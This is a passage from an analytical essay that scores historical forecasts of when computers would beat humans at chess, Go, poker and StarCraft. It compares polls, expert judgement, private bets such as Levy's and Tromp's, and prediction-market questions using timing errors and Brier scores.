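The thread gives the dates of four people. Larry Kaufman was the closest with 1995 (−0.4). Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team said 1994 (−0.7), Levy said 2014 (+1.7), and Robert Hyatt said 2000, which was also the median. The median was about as accurate as Kaufman's forecast, and using it didn't require knowing in advance who would be the most accurate.

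Levy's answer is odd because he had already made a better forecast. In 1986 he extended the trend in programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. That forecast, made from a rating curve alone, has a timing error of −0.4. Three years later he answered from judgement and put the event twenty years after 1994.

By March 1993 Hyatt had changed his mind too. He told the newsgroup that the solution was farther off than most people had thought a couple of years earlier, and that he now suspected it would come between 2010 and 2020. He had spent years working on isolated passed pawns, which win some games and lose others. As a player he could usually tell which, but his program could not search deeply enough to find out. Deep Blue won four years later, so his new answer has an error of at least +2.0, against +0.5 for the old one. Like Allis on Go, he had correctly described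 a weakness, but programs won without overcoming it first.

Seven people in the thread, including Hyatt, predicted when a program would reach the champion's level or win a match. Their median answer was 2008, an error of +1.9. Seven volunteers are a much weaker sample than 43 people at a championship, and some of the seven may have read Hyatt's long, well-argued post before replying.

The question was also ambiguous. Levy had asked for the year in which a program would be able to "defeat the human World Champion", and posters wanted to know whether that meant one game or a match. Don Wedding answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Paul Rubin also said 1996 for a game but "never" for a match, because a champion who had seen the machines improving would refuse to play one. Deep Blue did win a game against Kasparov in 1996. Hyatt, who had answered the 1989 survey, said he had assumed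 a match, since the best programs could already expect to take one game in twenty from Kasparov, but it is not known what the other 42 respondents assumed.

### Hearn's poll of Go programmers

In February 2009 Hearn asked the computer-go mailing list how long it would be until a computer beat any professional in an even game, and how long until one could routinely beat the best professionals. He wanted figures for a talk that Saturday at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and he admitted that the poll was not very scientific.

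It was unscientific partly because the same message contained his calculation of 32 years and his feeling that ten was more reasonable, so anyone who replied had both numbers in mind. One member answered that professional-level programs would be possible within 20 years, and expected the gain to come from better algorithms and clusters of small, cheap processors. This was correct as an upper limit, but has an error of +1.5 if treated as a predicted date.

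The two questions had almost the same answer. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 6.7 years after the poll and Lee Sedol 7.1 years after. If May 2017 is used as the date for beating the best player, the second wait was 8.3 years. Hearn's intuitive estimate of ten years therefore has an error of +0.6 on the first question and +0.5 or +0.3 on the second, depending on the date.

A match at the meeting provided more evidence than the poll did. Hearn (2009) reported to the list that The Many Faces of Go, running on a 32-core cluster that Microsoft supplied, beat the 1-dan professional James Kerwin by 4.5 points with a seven-stone handicap. He did not report a tally of the poll.

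Many Faces beat Kerwin with seven stones, two fewer than MoGo had needed against Myungwan Kim in August 2008, but Kerwin held a much lower rank than Kim. On computer-go.info's scale, a professional 1 dan counts as about 6⅓, so Many Faces' win puts it at about −0.2, against 0.2 for MoGo. The two programs were therefore at roughly the same level, but Many Faces used 32 cores and MoGo 800. That is 4.6 fewer doublings, worth 2.3 stones at Hearn's rate of two doublings per stone. One game each is thin evidence, and the cores were not identical, but the results suggest that better software was contributing far more than Hearn's calculation allowed for.

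Little of this reached the public. In a May 2009 interview, *Robert Hearn, computer scientist*, Torrice wrote that MoGo and Many Faces had "bested human champions in Go" but did not mention the handicaps. People who had learned about computer Go from the press would have answered a survey believing that computers had already reached the milestone.

### Polls on the next rank

The forum Life in 19x19 ran polls on a narrower question. A poll posted on 1 June 2011 in the thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* asked how long it would be until a program consistently held 6 dan on the KGS server. Of 30 voters, 15 chose "under a year", which meant six months to a year. Four expected it sooner, seven later, two said never, and two picked a joke answer about machines taking over the world.

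The half who chose that bracket were right, because the wait was a little over nine months. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012), the same person reported on 14 March 2012 that Zen19D, a version of Zen running on several linked computers, had reached 6 dan and won 7 of its first 14 rated games there. Two days later it had won 62% of 58 games.

The voters also beat the trend in the opening post, where Zen had gone from first holding 3 dan in August 2010 to holding 5 dan ten months later. At that rate, Zen would have reached the next grade in another five months, an error of −0.9. Most voters correctly allowed for some slowing.

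The rank came from fast games, in which each player had nine periods of 15 seconds. Programs played about one stone worse at slower speeds because people used the extra time better, which is why this account ranked higher than Zen does in the yearly figures used earlier. Zen's slower account reached 5 dan seven months after the fast one did. Someone who took "6 dan" to mean a rank in serious games could therefore say that the poll's answer was too early.

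In the same post yoyoma opened a poll on when programs would reach 7 dan. This time 22 of 27 voters expected it within two years, and the median answer was one to two years. Yoyoma was surprised that so few chose the longer options. Another member replied that a few years earlier many doubters had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall, which had not happened.

A version of Zen reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, almost four years after the poll. Nobody had chosen the poll's bracket for three to five years. One member objected that nearly all of Zen's games were handicap games against weaker players, with only one even game against a 7 dan, but within days it had beaten two 7 dans and two 8 dans.

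The voters in the two polls came from the same forum and answered nearly the same question nine months apart. Their predictions were about right in 2011 but too early by a factor of two to four in 2012. Both times, they seem to have assumed that programs would keep improving at roughly their recent pace.

### A century for Go, and then a decade

The pace of progress had less influence on the predictions of people further from the game. In June 2012, at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, a moderator asked an audience of leading computer scientists when a computer would master Go. He counted down from 100 years by tens while people raised their hands. One man raised his for less than ten years. Zen had beaten Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap three months earlier, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later.

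The audience knew a lot about computing, but probably few of them had followed Go programs closely. They had also just heard Thompson describe how optimistic his chess colleagues had been and predict that computers would take a very long time to win at Go, and they voted in front of one another. Some may have taken "90 years" to mean "within 90 years", a prediction that proved correct. The show of hands is therefore poor evidence of what each person believed, though it is good evidence of how errors become correlated.

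Three years later, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015) polled the forum's members again. The options were 2020, 2025, 2030 and "2035+", and 18 of the 21 voters chose 2025 or later. The poll ran from 25 June to 3 October 2015. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui that October and beat Lee Sedol less than nine months after the poll opened.

| Poll | Votes | Middle answer | What happened | Timing error |
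|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion, 1989 | 43 | 2000 | May 1997 | +0.5 |
| Program at 6 dan on KGS, June 2011 | 30 | 6 to 12 months | 9 months | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Program at 7 dan on KGS, March 2012 | 27 | 1 to 2 years | 3.9 years | −2.0 to −1.0 |
| Program at 9 dan, June 2015 | 21 | 2025 | March 2016 | +3.8 |

The error of +3.8 is the largest of any dated forecast for Go here, and it is still +2.4 when measured against the May 2017 date. Part of the error came from the poll's design. Voters who expected a win within a year had no option to choose, and the best available answer, 2020, has an error of +2.8. Members also asked which 9 dan the question meant, since the rank differed between servers and from a professional 9 dan.

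The discussion below the poll was more informative than the vote, which gave members equal weight and left out their reasons. One member argued that Go programs had improved in jumps, and that they might soon use a neural network to pick a few candidate moves and Monte Carlo tree search to choose between them, much as AlphaGo later did. He thought it too early to name a date. Another member chose 2030 partly because he believed a program had just beaten Cho Chikun with three stones. The program had lost, so he would presumably have chosen a later date had he remembered correctly.

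### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

All these polls were small and informal. In 2016 AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers about general AI and 32 specific tasks. Respondents estimated the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

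Levermore (2023) graded the answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Eight of the tasks concern games. The table gives the median answer for each task, his judgement of whether programs had done it, and a probability calculated from the answers in two ways.

| Task | 10%, 50% and 90% (years) | Done by February 2023? | Probability, rounded | Probability, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
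| Win at StarCraft | 2, 5, 10 | No | 50% | 54% |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Win at Go with far less practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | No | 10% | 26% |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | No | 10% | 14% |
| Win at Atari after 20 minutes' training | 2, 5, 10 | No | 50% | 54% |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | No | 50% | 80% |
| Win at any random computer game | 5, 10, 15 | No | 10% | 14% |
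| Explain its own play concisely | 5, 10, 15 | Yes | 10% | 14% |

The forecasts were about when tasks would become feasible, which nobody can observe directly. If a laboratory does something in July 2019, it was feasible by July 2018 at the latest, but if no laboratory does it, it may still have been feasible. Levermore looked for public results and allowed a year for the work, so he compared results public by early 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

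He then rounded each task's probability to the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or to 10% if none had. StarCraft's 50% date was 5 years and its 90% date was 10 years, so at 5.5 years it counts as 50%. Under this rule, the forecasts for the 32 tasks have a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than always forecasting 50%.

To test whether the researchers' forecasts were generally too early or too late, he multiplied every predicted wait by 1.5, which worsened the score to about 0.27, and then divided every wait by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. He also randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, which gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks were nearer, though he shuffled the forecasts only once.

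### Scoring the games alone

The same rule gives the eight game tasks a Brier score of 0.20, about the same as the other tasks. But half of the total error comes from one task, explaining play, which the researchers thought unlikely so soon and which language models can now do to some extent. That task isn't about winning, and the other seven score 0.11, which looks excellent.

Much of that comes from the rounding. Levermore thought rounding was unfair to the researchers, which is true for tasks that programs did early, but it improves the researchers' score on tasks that programs had not done. The median researcher gave programs a 50% chance of succeeding at Angry Birds by year 4 and a 90% chance by year 6. A straight line between those points gives 80% at 5.5 years, but the rounding rule gives 50%. If straight lines replace rounding for every task, the games score 0.26, or 0.19 without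 the item on explaining, while the score for all 32 tasks hardly changes.

The disputed judgements move the score further, though one of the most argued-over does nothing to the rounded figure.

| Judgement changed | Score, rounded | Score, interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| StarCraft counts as done | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Angry Birds counts as feasible | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Explaining play counts as not done | 0.10 | 0.17 |
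| Poker counts as not done | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| All Atari games count as done | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Because the rounded forecast for StarCraft is 50%, the score is the same whether or not AlphaStar counts as success. After readers objected to the first version of the grading, the revised version changed StarCraft from done to not done and explaining play from not done to done. The overall score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, and by this arithmetic all of the rise came from explaining play.

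The poker judgement is based on Pluribus's win over professionals, and it is open to challenge because no program has won the World Series of Poker. The Atari task could be counted as done because DeepMind reported in 2020 that its program Agent57 had passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games. If that is enough, programs finished the task in under four years, compared with a median forecast of ten.

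Angry Birds is the clearest case of a mismatch between what the surveyed researchers forecast and what was graded. They put it among the easiest tasks, but no leading laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt at it. They forecast that a laboratory could do it, and nobody has shown that to be wrong.

Even so, progress on the games was slower than the researchers expected. Their interpolated probabilities add up to about 3.5 game tasks done by early 2023, but Levermore counted two. Multiplying all the forecast waits by 1.5 would have improved the rounded score for the games from 0.20 to 0.14, although it would have worsened the score for the whole list. Levermore found that progress was also slower than forecast in robotics, but faster in writing text and code. These errors roughly cancelled out over all 32 tasks. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to be done, and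 he counted ten.

The survey can be compared with the other methods on single games. The median for poker was three years, and Pluribus appeared 2.9 years after the survey, so the error is almost zero, or +0.7 if the task became feasible a year before Pluribus. The median for StarCraft was five years. If AlphaStar's Grandmaster rank counts as success, the error is between +0.6 and +1.2. If a program must beat the best players, the error is about −1 and still falling, unless a laboratory could have built such a program but chose not to.

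By October 2026 the survey was just over ten years old, and several of its dates had passed. If the other 2023 judgements still held, the rounded score for the eight games would be 0.30. Without the one-year allowance for feasibility it would be 0.43, because the 90% dates for StarCraft and for learning Atari in 20 minutes would have passed too. The score depends too heavily on one year, and on whether anyone tried, to support a firm verdict on the researchers.

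### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for a task to have a 50% chance of being feasible for AI, and others how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers should agree, but often they didn't. For writing a top-forty song, the first group gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, while the second gave a median chance of 27.5% within ten years.

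If the chance of success is the same every year, a 27.5% chance after ten years implies an even chance after about 22. Changing the form of the question therefore roughly doubled the forecast wait, equivalent to a timing error of one whole step. Answers to the same survey's question on human-level AI differed by about as much.

The survey's organizers reported that asking for probabilities consistently gave later forecasts than asking for dates. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that it gave later forecasts for five, made no difference for three, and gave earlier forecasts for two. Among the game tasks, the forecasts for playing any random game and for explaining play were later, and the forecast for Atari was the same. He graded only the date answers, because the earliest deadline in the probability questions, ten years, had not yet passed. Since programs took longer to reach most of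 the game milestones than the dates implied, the probability answers would probably have scored somewhat better on games and worse on text and code.

Averaging more people's answers would not have revealed any of this. If everyone answers the same form of the question, the form affects every answer. This acts like a correlation between their errors, which a larger sample cannot remove.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. For several of the 32 tasks that programs had arguably already done, the median respondent still expected a wait of some years. The forecasts had moved in the right direction, with the median for answering open-ended questions falling from ten years to roughly three, but a system released a few months later could do much of that. The wording of the question may partly explain the long forecasts, since "how many years until" suggests that the answer isn't zero, and a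 strict reader could doubt that programs had done exactly what the task described. Some respondents were probably also unaware of results outside their own specialty, which would have made their forecasts, and therefore the median, less reliable.

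## Bets, bookmakers and prediction markets

People who answer a survey lose no money if they are wrong. In 1997 John Tromp, a researcher and amateur Go player, wondered whether people who had just replied to a poll about Go programs would be as optimistic if they had to bet $1,000 on their estimates. Darren Cook, who had run the poll, took the bet.

Having money at stake should make people think harder, and it discourages those who know little from taking part. But it also attracts people who bet for fun or out of loyalty to one side. How much a bet reveals about the chance of an event depends on the kind of bet.

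### From odds to a probability

In a private wager, two people agree on the stakes and terms. If they stake the same amount, each presumably thinks they have at least an even chance of winning, but the bet doesn't show whether they would put that chance at 51% or 99%.

A bookmaker offers odds to anyone and sets them to leave a profit. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.50 on a human champion and 2.50 on a program, so a winning £1 bet returns £1.50 or £2.50, including the stake. Dividing 1 by each figure gives chances of 66.7% and 40%. These add up to 106.7%, and the extra 6.7% is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each chance by 1.067 removes the margin and leaves 62.5% for the champion and 37.5% for the program. This assumes that the margin raised both chances by the same proportion. If it raised only the program's, the program's chance would be 33.3%.

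Crowd forecasts usually involve no money. People submit probabilities to a website, which combines them into one figure and later scores each person against the outcome.

In a prediction market, people trade coupons that pay a fixed sum if a claim turns out to be true. The highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept give a range for the claim's probability. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) describes a small market of this kind, which covered future technologies but not games. The market's range for the claim that someone would copy a human mind into a computer before 2030 was 20% to 60%, too wide to be of much use.

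Interest makes long-range prices harder to read as probabilities. If money earns 5% a year, a coupon that is certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only 61 cents now, which looks like a 61% chance. The Foresight Institute reduced this problem by investing the participants' money in a stock-market fund. Few bettors on games have had this arrangement, and the best-known long bets were private wagers.

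### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and that McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. Levy recalls in *The History of Computer Chess*, a chess.com article by Ginger_GM, that he was earning £895 a year at the time. Two more researchers, Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki, later joined McCarthy's side and more than doubled the stakes.

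Levy grew more confident as the years passed. In a 1973 passage quoted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. This part of his forecast was correct, as he did not lose a match to a program until 1989.

Levy played the deciding match against the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto in August and September 1978. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a score of 3½–1½ (Chess Programming Wiki). Ginger_GM blames the fourth-game loss on Levy's switch from his usual quiet style to a sharp opening called the Latvian Gambit. The program's 30% score corresponds to a rating 147 points below Levy's, though five games give only a rough estimate.

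McCarthy had talked of a program that could beat Levy, and almost exactly ten years later Chess 4.7 did beat him in one game. McCarthy still lost the bet, because its terms required winning a match. People discussing Levy's 1989 survey later had trouble with the same ambiguity between winning a game and winning a match.

Winning a private bet doesn't guarantee payment. In a February 1979 letter, reproduced in the Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*, Levy reported that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had paid promptly but Kozdrowicki had not paid and was not responding constructively to calls and letters. A bettor who expects a one-in-four chance of not being paid after winning needs to be at least 57% sure of winning for an even bet to be worthwhile.

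Levy won a second bet, which ran for five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then offered a prize to the first team whose program could beat him, and Deep Thought did so in 1989, winning all four games. McCarthy's side had allowed ten years for a computer win that took about 21, a timing error of −1.1 or lower. The people who took the second bet were wrong by a similar factor, allowing five years for a win that took about ten.

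Some program may have been strong enough to beat Levy a few years before one did. If one reached that strength soon after his win in 1984, the error on the first bet would be about −0.7. Either way, McCarthy's side came closer than Simon and Newell, who had expected a computer to be world champion in ten years, but Levy was a much easier opponent.

### Scotch against vodka

Levy also made two bets about the chess ending of rook and pawn against rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS, a leading chess program, $100 that they couldn't make a computer play it correctly within a year. They paid him and admitted that they had not been able to start.

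In 1977 Levy made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the people behind the Soviet program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. He lost about a year later. The Russian paper *Computer analysis of rook end game* had appeared in August 1977, and one of its authors later wrote up the solution with Arlazarov, so Arlazarov may have known when he accepted the bet that his colleagues were close to solving the problem. Levy's earlier win showed only that the CHAOS team had made no progress.

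The 1974 argument also helped bring about computers that could play the ending. Ken Thompson recalls Levy telling him that they never would. Thompson went to his hotel room, worked out that a computer could store the right move for every position, and spent about ten years building tables of these moves.

### Tromp against Cook

Tromp bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He described himself in 1997 as a Dutch 1 kyu, but by 2010 he had been a European 2 dan for several years, according to computer-go.info. If the two rank systems are comparable, the programs had to improve by two more grades than Cook would have expected, or two years of progress at Grace's estimate of one stone a year.

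Cook and Tromp arranged the match in London for the last four days of December 2010, and cut it to seven games at a slower pace. The original 1997 terms allowed Cook to use any hardware he could bring to the venue. The two later agreed on a $5,000 hardware limit, then compromised by letting Cook use a remote computer after the second game.

Cook's choice of program probably mattered more. Zen's rank on the KGS server suggested that it could beat Tromp, but its author did not enter it. Cook used The Many Faces of Go instead, and Tromp won 4–0. In a poll attached to *The Shodan Go Bet* (shapenaji, 2010), a Life in 19x19 thread, 22 voters had picked Tromp and seven had picked the computer.

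Tromp played a rematch in January 2012, this time against Zen, and lost 3–1. Cook had allowed 13½ years from the middle of 1997 and the win took 14½, a timing error of −0.1 on the most generous reading. McCarthy's side was out by a factor of two on the same reading. Both lost their whole stake, because neither bet paid anything for a near miss.

Some spectators had a good sense of when a program would be strong enough to beat Tromp. In comments on Polldaddy before the first match, Terry McIntyre expected a computer to be playing at European 2 dan by the end of 2011. Zen beat Tromp about two weeks after that date. Another commenter, apparently a developer of Many Faces, expected programs to reach European 1 dan within a few years but doubted that any program of the time could, however much computing power it had.

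### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

Forecasting sites began posting questions about Go shortly before programs started to beat professionals in public. Metaculus opened *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on 22 December 2015. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast was 30% until DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and 90% afterwards. The forecasters who gave the lower probability did not know that a program had already beaten a professional.

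The crowd's final forecast of 90% was good, but its average performance over the life of the question was worse than forecasting 50% throughout. It scored −4.4 on Metaculus's scale, where forecasting 50% throughout scores 0 and being certain and right throughout scores 100.

A second site, Good Judgment Open, opened a question on the match with Lee on 2 February 2016. *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 1,224 forecasts from 571 people, and the crowd's final probability of an AlphaGo win was 98%. The question closed at 01:00 UTC on 12 March, three hours before the third game, with AlphaGo leading 2–0.

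Lee then had to win three games in a row. Even if each game had been a coin toss, AlphaGo would have had an 87.5% chance of winning the match, so the score accounted for most of the 98%. People who later checked the site's records found that the consensus had been fairly steady since early February and was 65% on 8 March, the day before the first game. Another site's forecast was 64%.

The crowd's forecast of 65% gets a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.0004 for a forecast of 98%. Brundage had also given 65%, so the crowd did no better than one well-informed person.

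Individual forecasts on the site varied widely. At least two superforecasters, Good Judgment's name for people with an especially good record, thought AlphaGo had almost no chance. One, whose reasoning appears in a comment thread on Good Judgment Open, put it at 5%. He argued that Lee was much stronger than Fan Hui, who had still won two of his games against AlphaGo. He also relied on the professional Myungwan Kim, who thought AlphaGo would stop improving if it mostly played against itself. He added that chess programs had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, so five months was very little time for AlphaGo to improve.

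Another user objected that DeepMind had chosen the date and offered a $1 million prize, and that a company that thought it had a 5% chance would have waited a month or two to improve the program. The superforecaster replied that he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. The objection was strong, though, because DeepMind had tested AlphaGo privately and chosen to play in March.

The second superforecaster gave AlphaGo an 8% chance. The same user asked whether he would take a bet that paid him $2 if Lee won and cost him $3 if AlphaGo won. This bet breaks even if AlphaGo's chance is 40%, and at 8% it would earn $1.60 on average (0.92 × 2 − 0.08 × 3). He agreed that it would be an easy choice but declined to bet, explaining in the Good Judgment Open thread that part of his 8% was "playing the game". Forecasters in a ranked contest have a reason to make bold forecasts, because one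 that comes true moves them past everyone who stayed near the consensus. Their forecasts may therefore be more extreme than their beliefs.

Some people bet on the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. In the Life in 19x19 thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, which includes CutFirstThinkLater (2016), one member reported that BitBet, a site that took bets in bitcoin, was offering about even odds. Somebody there had bet 10 bitcoin, then about $4,000, on AlphaGo. Another member warned that the site seemed to have suspended its payouts, which would make the odds a poor guide to what people believed.

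Go players were more confident in Lee. By the start of the first game, 28 voters in the forum's poll expected him to win 5–0, and only 17 expected AlphaGo to win by any score, including seven who correctly predicted 4–1. Kirby (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, recalled an interview in which Lee put his chance of winning any single game at about 80%. If the games were independent, that would give him a 94% chance of winning the match.

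CutFirstThinkLater thought Lee slightly more likely to win but would have bet on AlphaGo winning 5–0, because so few people expected it. A less likely result can be the better bet if it pays enough. For example, a bet with a 30% chance of winning makes money on average if it pays 5 to 1. CutFirstThinkLater changed his mind about the bet's value after seeing how many people on BitBet trusted Google to win.

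| Forecast for the match | Chance for AlphaGo | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, after AlphaGo had won two games | 98% | 0.0004 |
| Crowd, the day before the first game | 65% | 0.12 |
| BitBet, about even odds | 50% | 0.25 |
| Second superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 |
| Lee, from 80% per game | 6% | 0.89 |
| First superforecaster | 5% | 0.90 |

These are scores for one match, so they can't show which source is more reliable in general. A general comparison would also need the betting prices for Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov and for Libratus's match. In 2015, one forecaster watched four professionals beat Claudico, a program for two-player poker without fixed bet sizes, by a margin that was not statistically significant. Two of them didn't seem to be trying, and he worried that Lee might not take AlphaGo seriously either.

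After the second game, some forecasters became too confident in AlphaGo. Lee won the fourth game, but 73 people answering Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* had given him a 25% chance of winning at least one more, which is about 9% per game if the games are independent.

### How far ahead the crowds were looking

Most questions about games have been open for only a few weeks or days. Two later ones were about AlphaGo, which had already beaten Lee. Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) ran for a year, and its *OK, fine, can FIVE human Go masters defeat AlphaGo?* (2017) for two days. Metaculus' *Will the SAIDA Starcraft bot win the Student Starcraft AI Tournament?* (2019) was about a contest between bots.

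| Question | Time open | Last forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program beats a Go professional in 2016 | 10 weeks | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee | Under 6 weeks | 98% | Yes | 0.00 |
| Lee wins at least one of the last three games | A few days | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| A human beats AlphaGo in 2017 | 1 year | 1% | No | 0.00 |
| Five Go masters together beat AlphaGo | 2 days | 15% | No | 0.02 |
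| SAIDA wins the tournament | 18 days | 50% | No | 0.25 |

The average Brier score is 0.14, but it depends on when the crowd's forecasts are read. If the first two questions are scored at 30% and 65%, the crowd's figures before the Fan Hui announcement and before the first game with Lee, the average rises to 0.24, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Six questions are also too few for a firm estimate, and three of them are about games AlphaGo played after it had shown that it could beat Lee.

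None of the six asked when a milestone would be reached, and none ran for longer than a year. Hearn and Yamashita had tried the much harder task of forecasting, several years ahead, when computers would play evenly with the best Go players. Scores like these mostly measure how well crowds follow the news, so they are weak evidence that crowds predict technology well.

StarCraft provides a better test, because two questions asked for a date. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, the last median from 258 forecasters was 8 August 2019. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten professionals the month before. Forecasters had given just under a 25% chance of a win by that date. As with the Fan Hui match, they were still forecasting a win that had already happened in private.

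The timing error is +0.3 if the crowd's median forecast was already August 2019 in January 2017, and +1.0 if the median settled on that date in July 2018, half a year before the win. Brundage's 50% chance of a win by the end of 2018 was more accurate than the crowd's last forecast.

The harder question was Metaculus' *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* Its range of dates ended on 30 November 2023, and it resolved as later than that. The crowd's last forecast gave this outcome a probability of about 85%. If people could still change their forecasts near the end of the range, the probability should have been close to 100% by then, which would suggest that some of them had forecast much earlier and never updated. DeepMind considered its StarCraft II challenge complete in 2019, according to Scientific American, so the range may have ended without such a win because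 nobody was trying.

Forecasts on at least one long-range question about a game are harder to dismiss as reactions to news. Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022) is about Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. The question opened in July 2022 and can run until 2040. In one reading, the median forecast was December 2026, from 98 forecasters. By late October 2025 it had moved to July 2027, with 101 forecasters.

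## Whether errors follow the method, the era or the game

David Levy had spent two decades betting on computer chess. In a 1997 article written after Deep Blue's win, he compared people's guesses with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions that programs searched per second and one from their yearly gain in strength. He used the comparison to ask whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. Chess alone can't show whether errors come from the method or the game, because that requires comparing forecasts for several games on one scale.

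### The combined table

Seven more forecasts can be added to those already scored. Hsu and colleagues report that when Kasparov was asked in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way". Their machine beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Kasparov had ruled out a win for the next twelve years, so his timing error is at least +3.8, the largest in chess.

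In February 1990, Compute!'s *Deep Thought* reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer to be world champion within four years, but it took more than seven.

In the 1993 chess newsgroup thread where Matthew Phelps guessed early 1994, Steven Edwards described two bets. In 1985 he had bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 before the end of 1990. Hitech did so about a year before the deadline, so his opponent's forecast was slightly too late. Edwards then bet double or nothing that a program would reach the champion's level by the end of 1995, and Deep Blue won 16 months after that deadline.

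The other three concern Go. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, published the month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Levy wrote that since about 1994 he had been telling people that programs would reach world-champion level around 2035. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the champion in about a decade. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team essentially solved two-player limit poker, how long that would take. Bowling said five years at most.

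In the table, ≤ and ≥ mark limits that failed, so the true error is at least that far from zero. "Kept" marks a limit that held, and the number in brackets is the error it would have as a predicted date. A batch is a set of answers recorded in full at the time. A single is one person's statement, or a result known only from someone's memory. Individual answers to a poll don't have their own rows, and Brundage's Atari forecasts are missing because they gave probabilities, not dates.

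| Forecast | Method | Game | Made | Horizon (years) | Timing error | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | Judgement | Chess | 1957 | 10 | ≤ −2.0 | Single |
| McCarthy's side against Levy | Bet | Chess | 1968 | 10 | ≤ −1.1 | Single |
| Levy, no program at his rank before 2000 | Judgement | Chess | 1973 | 26 | ≥ +0.7 | Single |
| Second bet against Levy | Bet | Chess | 1979 | 5 | ≤ −1.0 | Single |
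| Programmers at a championship | Poll | Chess | About 1980 | 5 | −1.8 | Single (recalled) |
| Thompson | Judgement | Chess | About 1980 | 31 | +0.9 | Single (recalled) |
| Van den Herik | Judgement | Chess | 1983 | 16.5 | Kept (+0.25) | Single |
| Edwards's opponent | Bet | Chess | 1985 | 5.5 | ≥ +0.3 | Single |
| Levy's rating line | Curve | Chess | 1986 | 8 | −0.4 | Single |
| Kasparov, no grandmaster loss before 2000 | Judgement | Chess | 1988 | 12 | ≥ +3.8 | Single |
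| Edmonton survey | Poll | Chess | 1989 | 11 | +0.5 | Batch of 43 |
| Edwards | Bet | Chess | About 1990 | 6 | ≤ −0.3 | Single |
| Adams | Judgement | Chess | 1990 | 4 | ≤ −0.9 | Single |
| Kurzweil | Hardware | Chess | 1990 | 9.5 | Kept (+0.5) | Single |
| Deep Thought's makers | Hardware | Chess | 1990 | 1.7 | −1.9 | Single |
| Specialists' list for 2000 | Judgement | Several | 1990 | 10.5 | Three misses, −0.9 to −0.2 | Batch |
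| Newsgroup replies | Poll | Chess | 1993 | 15 | +1.9 | Batch of 7 |
| Levy, 2035 | Judgement | Go | From 1994 | 41 | +0.9 | Single |
| Hut | Judgement | Go | 1997 | 100 | +2.4 | Single |
| Cook against Tromp | Bet | Go | 1997 | 13.5 | ≤ −0.1 | Single |
| Specialists' list for 2010 | Judgement | Several | 2000 | 10 | One miss, ≤ −1.2 | Batch |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | Hardware | Go | 2007 | 10 | Kept (+0.25) | Single |
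| Hearn's calculation | Hardware | Go | 2008 | 32 | +2.1 | Single |
| Hearn's feeling | Judgement | Go | 2008 | 10 | +0.4 | Single |
| Reply to Hearn's poll | Judgement | Go | 2009 | 20 | Kept (+1.5) | Single |
| Yamashita | Curve | Go | 2011 | 4 | −0.2 | Single |
| Forum, 6 dan | Poll | Go | 2011 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.7 to +0.3 | Batch of 30 |
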